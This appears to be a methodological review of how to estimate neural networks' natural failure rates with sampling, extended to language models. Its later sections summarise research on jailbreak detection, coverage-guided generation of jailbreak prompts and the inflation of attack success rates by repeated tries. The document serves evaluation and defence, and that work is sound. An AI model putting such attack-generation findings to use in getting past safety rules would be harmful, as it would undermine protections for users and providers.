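When the model is accurate, most of the labels only confirm right answers. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) tested a digit classifier that misclassifies 0.95% of images. Of 30 small random samples, 18 contained no errors and so gave an estimated accuracy of 100%. Random sampling is still unbiased, meaning its estimates average out to the true rate, but the most common estimate here was too optimistic. A tester who finds no errors in 200 random inputs can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about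 1.5%.

### An invented example with two confidence groups

Testers can often guess where the errors are. A classifier's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any class, and errors tend to be more common where confidence is low. In a made-up example, a pool of 10,000 operational inputs contains 500 low-confidence inputs, of which the model gets 20% wrong, and 9,500 high-confidence inputs, of which it gets 0.5% wrong. The natural failure rate is

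$$0.05 \times 20\% + 0.95 \times 0.5\% = 1.475\%$$

A tester looking for errors labels 180 low-confidence and 20 high-confidence inputs. About 36 of the 200 (18%) fail, which is twelve times the true rate.

Stratified estimation corrects this. The tester works out the error rate $\hat p_h$ in each group $h$ separately and weights it by the group's share $W_h$ of the pool:

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\, \hat p_h \qquad\qquad \text{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\, \frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

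For a fixed total number of labels, the standard error is smallest when the number of labels in each group, $n_h$, is proportional to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. This rule, called Neyman allocation, assigns 46 labels to low-confidence inputs and 154 to high-confidence inputs here.

| Sample of 200 | Low / high confidence | Errors found | Raw failure share | SE of the estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
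| Error-seeking, weighted | 180 / 20 | 36 | 18% | 1.51 |
| Best split, weighted | 46 / 154 | 10 | 5% | 0.62 |
| Proportional to group size | 10 / 190 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.80 |
| Simple random | about 10 / 190 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.85 |

Weighting removes the bias from the error-seeking sample but leaves a standard error as large as the rate itself, because only 20 inputs represent 95% of the pool. About nine times in ten, none of the 20 fails and the estimate is around 1%. When one fails, the estimate rises to almost 6%. These 200 labels estimate the rate about as precisely as 64 random ones would, while the best split of 200 labels would match about 384 random ones.

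Finding errors and estimating their rate therefore require different samples. The best split for estimating the rate finds fewer than a third as many errors as the error-seeking sample, and the tester needs a rough idea of each group's error rate to calculate that split. Labelling in proportion to group size requires no such guess and is the safe choice, but it improves little on random sampling.

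### Weighting by the chance of selection

A tester can also give every input its own probability of selection, for example a higher one for lower confidence. If each draw picks input $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{z_i}{N\pi_i}$$

In simple random sampling, every $\pi_i$ is $1/N$, so each error has a weight of 1. In the invented example, drawing from the low-confidence group 90% of the time gives each low-confidence error a weight of 0.056 and each high-confidence error a weight of 9.5. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that without these weights, the average describes the wrong population.

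The weighted results are no longer just 0 or 1, so the usual binomial confidence intervals don't apply. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) makes this point about failure probabilities in general. Large weights also make the estimate erratic.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* limits the weights by sampling from the target distribution with probability $1-\alpha$ and from wherever errors seem likely with probability $\alpha$. No weight can then exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. In the invented example, drawing half the sample at random and half from the low-confidence group would give about 105 low-confidence and 95 high-confidence inputs. That sample would find about 21 errors with a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is more errors and a smaller standard error than simple random sampling would give. A planned mixture can therefore both find errors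 and estimate the failure rate fairly well, though it isn't the best choice for either aim alone.

### Why attacked inputs cannot be reweighted

A tester can't use this weighting to estimate the natural failure rate from a set of PGD images. The weight is how often an input arises in use relative to how likely the procedure was to choose it. The tester knows both for a photograph from the pool, but an attacked image isn't in the pool, and its probability in use is unknown and probably tiny. Nobody knows how likely the attack was to produce that particular image either, since that depends on the seed, the starting point and every step of the search.

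The search also gives most natural inputs no chance of being sampled, and weighting the sample can't account for errors on those inputs. The same is true if a tester takes only the 200 inputs from a natural pool on which the model is least confident. In either case, the tester needs a separate sample, drawn with known probabilities, to estimate the natural failure rate.

Some procedures that look for errors select cases with known probabilities. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples text from an amplified version of a language model that fails more often than the version of interest. The probability of any given text can be computed under both versions, so the ratio of the two probabilities can serve as the weight. One batch of 1,024 outputs contained 124 failures. The estimate is unreliable if a few failures carry most of the weight, and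 it can miss kinds of failure that the amplified model rarely produces. ALE therefore uses the weighted estimate only to check its main estimate, which extrapolates from the amplified model by assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line.

### Coverage as a way to reduce variance

Li and colleagues used this statistical view to find a better use for the idea behind coverage. If $Z$ is the group or cell that an input belongs to, the variance of $z$ splits into two parts:

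$$\text{Var}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(z \mid Z)\big] + \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid Z]\big)$$

The first part is the variation within cells and the second is the variation between them. Sampling every cell in proportion removes the second part. In the invented example, the second part is only 12% of the total, so proportional sampling improves the estimate very little. If all the inputs in a cell behaved alike, as testers hope they do in ordinary programs, the first part would be zero. One test per cell would then give the exact failure rate, if the tester weighted each cell by its probability.

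The cells have to predict errors well but be few enough for a small sample to represent. Li and colleagues chose the neurons in the last hidden layer, just before the answer, and divided each one's output range into 20 sections. Their method starts with 30 random inputs. It then draws 300 random groups of five and adds the group that makes the sample most like the pool, repeating this until the labelling budget runs out. To measure the likeness, it computes the cross-entropy for each neuron and takes the average:

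$$-\sum_z P_S(z)\, \log P_T(z)$$

Here $P_S(z)$ is the share of the pool in section $z$, and $P_T(z)$ is the share of the sample there. If every section held an equal share of the pool, minimising this would spread the sample evenly, as a coverage criterion does. With the real shares, a section that many users' inputs reach gets more tests.

In 16 experiments on digits, steering and ImageNet, with samples of 35 to 180 inputs, the estimates had 0.38 to 0.71 times the variance of those from simple random sampling. The average was 0.51, so the method needed about half as many labels for the same precision.

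Later comparisons cast doubt on that saving. Guerriero and colleagues tried the method on five models with 200 labels, and it was more precise than random sampling on only two. On the least accurate model, its estimates began to move away from the true rate as they added labels. The claim that the method is unbiased relies on the sample matching the pool's distribution over cells exactly, which a small sample can't do. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage. On steering models, the method's average error was 10.0 points, against 1.6 for random sampling.

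### When confidence misleads

Li and colleagues also tried grouping inputs by confidence. They gave 20% of the labels to the most confident 80% of inputs, and 40% to each of the two remaining tenths. On three digit classifiers with ordinary training, the variance was 0.20 to 0.38 times that of random sampling, lower than with their own method.

They then trained three classifiers on digits with two of the labels swapped, such as 8 and 0. A model trained this way labels an 8 as a 0, possibly with full confidence. It mislabels about a fifth of the real test set, and many of these errors fall in the high-confidence group, where few examples are selected for labeling. The variance was now 2.9 to 3.8 times that of random sampling.

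The allocation explains that range. If confidence had nothing to do with errors, the variance relative to random sampling would be

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.2} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.4} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.4} = 3.25$$

The estimate remains unbiased, but the tester has used most of the labels on a fifth of the pool for no benefit. This is a problem because people do operational testing when they suspect that a model doesn't fit the field data, which is when its confidence is least trustworthy.

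### Finding errors and estimating accuracy with one sample

Guerriero and colleagues designed DeepEST both to find failures and to estimate their natural rate. It picks the first input at random. For each later input, it has a 0.8 probability of using a score based on signs of likely error, such as low confidence or distance from the training data. Otherwise, it picks at random. The random draws guarantee every remaining input a known chance of selection and keep the weights at or below 5.

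They drew 200 tests from pools of 10,000 images and repeated this 30 times for each model. The table compares random sampling with two versions of DeepEST, one guided by confidence alone and the other by both confidence and distance from the training data. Relative precision is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of DeepEST, so values above 1 mean DeepEST had the lower error.

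| Model (true error rate) | Errors found: random | Confidence | Combined | Relative precision: confidence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, digits (0.95%) | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.86 |
| LeNet-5, digits (1.32%) | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.81 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 (19.3%) | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.81 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 (6.4%) | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
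| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 (29.5%) | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The version that found the most errors was less precise than random sampling on every model. The combined version found fewer errors but was more precise than random sampling on three of the five models, by a wide margin on digits. This suggests that one sample can be used both to find errors and to estimate the failure rate, although a tester couldn't have known beforehand which models it would suit. According to the abstract, DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times as many errors as its rivals, but on two models even the confidence version found fewer than three times as many as random sampling.

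*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compares eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two steering models. With 200 labels and confidence as the guide, the average number of errors found on digits was 14.6 for random sampling, 38.4 for stratified sampling, 69.8 for sampling in proportion to low confidence, and 80.5 for DeepEST. Stratified sampling ranked among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons. Sampling in proportion to the guide ranked among the best three for the trade-off between precision and errors found in 23 of 24. However, most methods had statistically similar precision, so the rankings may exaggerate the differences.

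DeepEST was one of the two least precise methods. The other first picked a group of inputs, with probability proportional to the group's suspected errors, and then picked an input within it. Its estimates jumped whenever it found an error that the model had made with high confidence, as the weighted estimate does in the invented example. Sampling purely in proportion to low confidence would leave any errors made with a reported confidence of exactly 1 out of the estimate, because those inputs have no chance of selection.

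### Replications on code and under shifted data

The conflict between the two aims also appears in language models that classify program code. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, tested 13 sampling methods on 17 such models. The table gives results for nine models that detect technical debt, meaning code that its developers have admitted needs rework. Every method except random sampling uses distance-based surprise to guide selection. The error is the root mean squared difference between estimated and true accuracy with 200 labels.

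| Method | Error of the estimate (points) | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 3.4 | 79.8 |
| K-centre strata | 2.1 | 79.7 |
| Sampling in proportion to surprise | 3.1 | 88.7 |
| Adaptive allocation to failing strata | 4.0 | 126.2 |
| DeepEST | 8.3 | 119.3 |

K-centre strata are groups built around surprise scores that lie as far apart as possible, so they cover every level of surprise. They gave the best estimate but found no more failures than random sampling. The two methods that found the most failures gave worse estimates than random sampling. Some of the gain from K-centre strata comes from never labelling the same input twice. With only 1,255 inputs, avoiding repeats alone would reduce the error of random sampling from 3.4 to about 3.1 points. On vulnerability detection, K-centre strata reduced the error only from 3.4 to between 2.8 and 3.3 points, depending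 on the guide.

Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods on images, text and Android apps, including data that differed from the training set. On classification tasks, random sampling had the lowest average error in estimating accuracy, at 1.97 points, while DeepEST's error was 22.68. DeepEST's figure is misleading because they calculated accuracy directly from the selected inputs, apparently without applying DeepEST's weights. On a LeNet-5 with a true error rate of 1.32%, DeepEST found about 35 failures in an average of 125 tests, or 28%. Subtracting the true rate gives about 26.7 points, close to the reported error of 26.35. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about DeepEST, but it shows how far the raw failure rate in an error-seeking sample can be from the true rate.

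### Active testing

Active testing chooses each new label in the light of earlier results and corrects for the choice. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses an estimator known as LURE, for which *ProEval* (2026) gives the formula. If $q_m$ is the probability with which the tester picked the $m$-th input from those still unlabelled, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\left(1 + \frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)\right) z_m$$

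When the choice is random, $q_m$ is $1/(N-m+1)$, the inner bracket is zero and the formula becomes the ordinary average. LURE and random sampling are both unbiased, so active testing is worthwhile only if its choices reduce the variance. A second model usually guides the choices. In one of *ProEval*'s comparisons, that model uses the results of 11 other systems to estimate which questions are likely to cause errors.

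*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) adds automatic predictions for the whole pool. Labels are then needed only to correct errors in those predictions, so the tester concentrates labeling on the inputs with the most doubtful predictions. The paper reports smaller errors than existing methods and narrower confidence intervals with substantially fewer labels.

### Giving adversarial regions an operational probability

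Adversarial examples can help estimate the natural failure rate if the tester knows how often similar inputs occur. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) call adversarial examples "operational" if they are relatively likely to appear in future use. They argue that testers who ignore this likelihood are likely to waste their budget on unrealistic or very rare examples.

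Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, turn the idea into an estimate. They divide the input space into small cells, measure the error rate $\lambda_i$ on random points in each cell $i$, and weight it by the probability $Op_i$ that an operational input falls there:

$$p = \sum_i Op_i\, \lambda_i$$

A cell full of errors therefore adds almost nothing if users hardly ever reach it.

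The method depends on six assumptions:

- The uncertainties in the cell probabilities and error rates are independent.
- Inputs with different right answers are at least a minimum distance apart, and the available data reveal that distance.
- The available data are a random sample from the operational distribution.
- All inputs in a small enough cell have the same right answer.
- The model does better than random guessing in every cell.
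- Inputs are spread uniformly within each cell.

The fifth assumption is the most troubling because the method treats the model's own majority answer as correct in cells without labelled data. If the model is consistently wrong in such a cell, the method records no errors there. The paper acknowledges that this is a strong assumption if the model performs very poorly in some regions.

| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Average cell error, unweighted | Estimate weighted by use |
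|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Weighting made a large difference on MNIST, where the cells with many errors were evidently not the ones with the most digits. The CIFAR-10 estimate of 23.4% is harder to believe. If the dataset represents actual use, as the method assumes, the ordinary test error of 8.5% already estimates the natural failure rate. The higher figure probably includes many errors on images with random pixel changes, which users would seldom send. For images, the method also examined only the most probable cells, in a compressed version of the input space, and gave no confidence limits.

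The limits for the simpler datasets contain a mistake. For the points in a square, the reported upper limit is 0.490%, barely above the estimate. The calculation seems to add a multiple of the variance, where the formula uses the standard deviation. Using the standard deviation would raise the limit to about 0.9%, which is still only half the ordinary test error.

### Unknown and shifting operational distributions

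All these estimates depend on the pool of inputs resembling future use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) discusses an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. The same model's expected accuracy would be 87% for a user with nine tasks of the first kind for every one of the second, and 59% for a user with the reverse proportions.

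Logs from actual use are better evidence than a public dataset, but they can have few examples of important tasks, and users who report errors may not be typical. Before release there are no logs. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) describes a similar problem in ordinary programs, where a test plan that is optimal for one pattern of use can do badly under another. It recommends a plan that does reasonably well across the plausible patterns.

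A tester can calculate such a range from stratified results without any new labels, as long as the error rate within each group stays the same. In the invented example, the natural failure rate would be 0.9% if low-confidence inputs made up 2% of use and 4.4% if they made up 20%.

That condition fails if the inputs within a group change. After a camera gets dirty, a driving model might make more errors at every level of confidence, and the old group rates would then be too low whatever the mix of groups. Unlabelled data can reveal some changes. Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the estimated distribution while the system runs and watching for sudden shifts. Measuring the new error rate still requires labelling a sample of current inputs, including some on which the model is confident.

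## Language models: jailbreak prompts and questions chosen because models failed them

Researchers now apply coverage criteria to language models and often validate the criteria with jailbreak prompts, which people write to make a model break its safety rules. A criterion that responds to these prompts might help recognise attacks, judge whether a safety test suite is thorough, or find ordinary errors, such as a wrong answer to an honest question, but each use needs its own evidence.

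### Neuron coverage on jailbreak prompts

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested five criteria on four models, two of which (OPT-125M and Pythia-12B) had no safety training. They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and either added 500 other queries or replaced 500 of the originals with them. The table gives the average change in neuron coverage in the models' attention layers, which combine information from different words.

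| The 500 other queries | Added | Swapped in |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of ordinary queries | +3.2% | −4.0% |
| Plain harmful requests | +6.2% | −0.1% |
| Jailbreak prompts | +15.2% | +10.7% |

The remaining possible explanations for the 10.7% rise from swapping are the odd wording of jailbreak prompts and the model's failure to refuse them. Size can't explain the rise, and neither can harmful topics, because plain harmful requests left coverage almost unchanged.

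Wording seems the more likely cause. Adding jailbreak prompts raised coverage most on Pythia-12B (24.1%, compared with 7.5% for plain harmful requests), even though that model has no safety training to defeat. Zhou and colleagues note that jailbreak prompts often use unusual templates. In the models' other main layers, swapping in jailbreak prompts changed neuron coverage by only −0.5% on average.

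They then built a jailbreak detector. It counts the active neurons in each attention layer at the last word or word fragment of the query, and a small network classifies the query from those counts. They trained it on 2,500 ordinary queries and 2,500 jailbreak prompts. Its average accuracy over six test sets was 95.2% on OPT-125M, 93.9% on Llama-2 and 91.7% on Pythia-12B, for an overall average of 93.61%.

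The result is good evidence that neuron counts can help recognise attacks. The detector also caught 77% to 100% of the prompts in three other sets of attacks, made with different methods. But it was most accurate on OPT-125M, which has no safety training, so it probably detects the style of jailbreak prompts rather than whether the model is about to break a rule. The labels also seem to depend only on which dataset a query came from, not on how the model answered it.

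The detector's accuracy does not measure how well it detects ordinary errors. One of the test sets was TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions tend to elicit common misconceptions from models. Zhou and colleagues labelled all of them as normal, so a detector that flagged the questions a model answered falsely would have lost accuracy.

The 93.61% figure also does not measure how well the detector would work in use, where attacks may be rare. On Llama-2, it caught 97% of the jailbreak prompts in the main test set and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the ordinary queries. If one query in 1,000 were an attack, a million queries would produce about 970 correct alarms and 44,000 false ones.

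Three comparisons would show what the neuron counts respond to:

- Put harmless requests into jailbreak templates. If the detector flags them, it is recognising the templates.
- Compare jailbreak prompts that the model obeyed with ones in the same template that it refused. A difference would suggest a link to safety failures.
- Compare ordinary questions that the model answered wrongly with ones it answered correctly, matched for topic and length. Only this comparison tests for ordinary errors.

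The harmless requests in templates would serve the same purpose as the noise texts in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

A small experiment on generating attacks comes closer to a fair test of coverage guidance. Another model rewrote five initial jailbreak prompts over five rounds. One version continued from the rewrite that raised coverage most, and the other continued from a random one. Both versions produced 250 prompts through repeated rewriting, so accumulated edits can't explain a difference as easily as they can in Ren and colleagues' fuzzer. By the fifth round, there were 32 successful prompts with guidance and 12 without.

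However, the guided version already led 6 to 2 in the first round, before coverage had influenced the choice of any starting prompt. That lead must be due to chance or some other difference between the runs. The experiment used only five starting prompts, so it would have to be repeated many times to tell whether coverage caused the rest of the gap.

### Coverage along directions taken from harmful prompts

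Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that most neurons are irrelevant to safety and only add noise to a coverage score. They run 100 harmful prompts through a model, record its internal activations, and find the 64 directions along which those activations vary most. The activation of direction $j$ on a prompt $x$ is

$$f_j(x) = v_j^{\top}\big(h(x) - \mu_0\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations, $\mu_0$ is its average over the 100 harmful prompts, and $v_j$ is the direction. The simplest of RACC's six criteria is the share of directions on which at least one prompt in the suite scores above 5. The others count such things as pairs of directions that are active together and clusters of similar prompts.

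The directions come only from harmful prompts, so they describe how harmful prompts differ from one another. Some may reflect a type of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and others may reflect phrasing.

Wei and colleagues designed RACC to ignore harmless prompts, which they call invalid inputs. A medical question that a model answers wrongly should therefore add nothing to the score. They offer RACC as a measure of whether a safety test suite is adequate, not as a way of finding ordinary errors.

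Their main experiment controls for suite size, which many earlier studies did not. They started with a suite of harmful prompts and added equal numbers of four kinds of prompt. The table gives the rise in RACC's six criteria and in five neuron criteria, averaged over three models and two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
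|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Paraphrases | 1.7% | 6.7% | 7.8% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 2.7% | 21.6% | 43.3% |
| Harmful prompts that had succeeded | 7.7% | 17.9% | 9.6% | 12.9% |

Harmless prompts add little to coverage under RACC, as intended, but add more than any other prompts under the neuron criteria. Wei and colleagues treat this as a defect of the neuron criteria. It is a defect for testing safety, but in a general test suite, harmless prompts on new subjects should increase coverage.

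The comparison that tests whether RACC responds to safety failures is between the first and last rows. Prompts that had succeeded raised the score more than other harmful prompts did, by 1.9 points on SorryBench and 6.9 points on ORBench. The neuron criteria showed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.9 and 5.0 points.

Other results in the same paper contradict that advantage. To check that RACC doesn't depend on its settings, Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment on Vicuna-7B, with three settings for each of the six criteria on both collections. In 29 of the 36 cases, successful prompts raised the score less than other harmful prompts did, and in three they raised it equally. Wei and colleagues nevertheless describe a consistent and substantial advantage for successful prompts. With the default settings on ORBench, the average rise was 2.9% for successful prompts and 7.0% for the others,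 whereas in the main experiment the rises for the same model were 12.5% and 9.1%.

Replacing some of the original prompts with successful attacks gave more favourable results, raising all six criteria on both collections with the default settings. But RACC's sensitivity to successful attacks is uncertain until someone explains why the results conflict.

The evidence that RACC measures variety is stronger. In suites of 100 prompts, increasing the number of harm categories from two to ten raised the RACC score by 52% and the neuron criteria by 1%. A tester could therefore use RACC to notice when a suite covers only a few kinds of harm. If the prompts already have category labels, though, counting the labels would be simpler.

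RACC can also miss kinds of harm that its designers didn't think of. When Wei and colleagues took the directions from two categories and tested on two others, the suite scored 25% lower than one from the original two. They present this as proof that RACC measures the intended concepts, but it also means that a suite about a new danger may score badly because the 100 starting prompts contained nothing like that danger.

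RACC did well at picking useful prompts from a mixed pool. In one test, half the candidates were paraphrases or harmless prompts. After a tester took half the batches in the order RACC's single-direction criteria recommended, the valid ratio on SorryBench was 0.75, compared with 0.25 for the neuron criteria and about 0.5 expected from a random order. In another test, 70% of the candidates were failed attacks. Halfway through, versions of RACC had found 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, compared with 89 for the neuron criteria.

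None of this shows directly that a suite with a higher score exposes more kinds of safety failure. To test that, researchers could apply the equal-size subset procedure to harmful prompts and count the distinct harms the model assisted with, instead of counting faults. They should leave some categories out of the 100 starting prompts and check whether the correlation also holds for the omitted categories.

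### Questions kept because a model got them wrong

The makers of some test sets for language models kept only questions that some model got wrong. Like the photographs in ImageNet-A (2019), these questions are unaltered but still come from a search for errors. A recent example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions (University of Sydney, 2026). Its makers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly, which explains why models at first did so much worse on it than on other tests.

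An invented example shows the effect on scores. Suppose model A fails 40% of the time on 500 questions in a pool of 10,000, and 0.5% of the time on the rest. If users ask all of them equally often, its natural failure rate is

$$0.05 \times 40\% + 0.95 \times 0.5\% \approx 2.5\%$$

A test maker puts each question to A four times and keeps those with at least one wrong answer. This leaves about 435 of the hard questions and 189 of the easy ones. On the resulting test, A fails 28% of the time, eleven times as often as in ordinary use.

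Selection can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model B fails on 5% of the pool, twice as often as A, but its errors are independent of A's. B still fails on about 5% of the selected questions, so it gets about 95% right, while A gets 72%. The test favours B because the test maker didn't use B's mistakes to choose the questions.

In a 2021 position paper on language benchmarks, Bowman and Dahl argued more broadly that adversarially built test sets guarantee poor results for current models but obscure the abilities that the benchmark should measure. Filtering can remove whole parts of a task that the chosen model already handles well, even though a competent system must also handle them. A later model could then lose the ability to handle those parts without scoring lower on the test.

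One argument for such test sets is that their questions expose real weaknesses. The models fail without anyone altering a photograph or adding strange text, and people can check that each question is fair. Developers who want to correct a model's unusual mistakes also need examples of them, which a small random sample may not contain.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind from questions that are easy for people. A typical one asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants with small changes, such as new names or a different layout, and kept those that at least one of seven models missed.

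Four people tried each original question without help. Kelly and colleagues dropped a question and its variants if fewer than three of the four people answered it correctly. They also removed questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four.

They asked 18 models every question six times. If a model answers question $j$ of a family correctly $c_j$ times out of six, its reliability score for the family is

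$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \bigg/ \binom{6}{4}$$

which estimates the chance of getting all four questions right four times each. One slip matters a great deal. A model with 23 right answers out of 24 scores 5/15, or 33%, for that family.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
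| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The five best models averaged 86% on the stricter score. A drop was inevitable because giving 16 right answers is harder than giving one. If errors had fallen at random, the average would have been about 60%, but the errors were concentrated in relatively few questions.

GPT-6.2 Astra was almost perfectly consistent on individual questions, although Kelly and colleagues present the gap between the two columns as a lack of consistency. It had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. Most of its errors were on about a dozen questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, however, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right.

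These are real weaknesses, and models from different companies share many of them. In 83 of the 122 families that at least two models failed, one question accounted for at least half of the failed attempts. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial puzzle while mostly solving the other three. A model classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon used less reasoning, its reliability score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

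The test therefore supports the claim that a very capable model can have a low floor, meaning that it repeatedly fails at some things people find easy. It doesn't show how often users run into those failures. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are not a uniform sample of everyday queries. They also chose questions for their "shock value", and 58% of them include an image. The 544 questions can't be reweighted to estimate the natural failure rate, because questions that the whole panel answered correctly could not be included. A count of those excluded questions would give a failure rate for the questions the researchers thought of, but not for the ones users ask.

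Selecting questions for the test raised human scores, the opposite of its effect on model scores. Individual people answered 80.3% of the candidate questions correctly but 90.8% of those in the final test, partly because a question was included only if at least three of the four people had solved it. The best models scored 96% to 98%, higher than either human figure, although the people had only one try and no calculators.

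Sixteen of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting the questions, so the questions weren't chosen because those models failed them, though they may have been chosen because their predecessors did. The panel of seven consisted of three models from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models share the weaknesses of the same company's older models, this choice would favour OpenAI, whose models took four of the top six places. OpenAI's models may instead be better at these tasks. Ranking the models separately on the questions that each company's panel models had missed would help to tell which explanation is right.

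### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Studies calculate attack success rates in different ways, so the rates are not necessarily easier to interpret than scores on a filtered test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a published rate is usually the share of harmful requests on which an attack achieved its goal, not the share of individual attempts that worked. The rate can therefore rise just because the attacker makes more attempts.

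They examine a study that reported 89% success for a new method and 31% for an older one. The new method generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the older method generated a single answer. If each answer has a chance $p$ of being harmful, the chance that at least one of $K$ answers is harmful is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $K = 392$, this is 98%, so an attack that rarely works on a single try can appear to work almost every time.

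Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama-2 model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, though with a different judge. Without repeated plain requests for comparison, most of that 88% might be wrongly attributed to the attack.

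The choice of requests also matters, because a model may count as unsafe for answering a harmless one. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities.

Finally, studies differ in how they decide whether an answer is harmful. Some look for particular words, some use a trained classifier, and others ask another language model. According to *SceneJailEval*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, these differences often produce inconsistent success rates even for the same data and models.

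Even using the same judge doesn't make two rates comparable. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share $t$ of the harmful answers and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, which happens if the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from the first model, and 90% and 30% from the second. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second model is less safe.

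If a researcher knows $t$ and $f$ for each model, they can recover the true rate by subtracting $f$ from the measured rate and dividing by $t - f$. For the second model, that gives $(0.60 - 0.30)/(0.90 - 0.30) = 0.5$. Estimating $t$ and $f$ requires people to check a sample of answers from every model. Attacks can also change $t$ and $f$. For example, the judge may misjudge answers more often when an attack makes a model ramble. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack.
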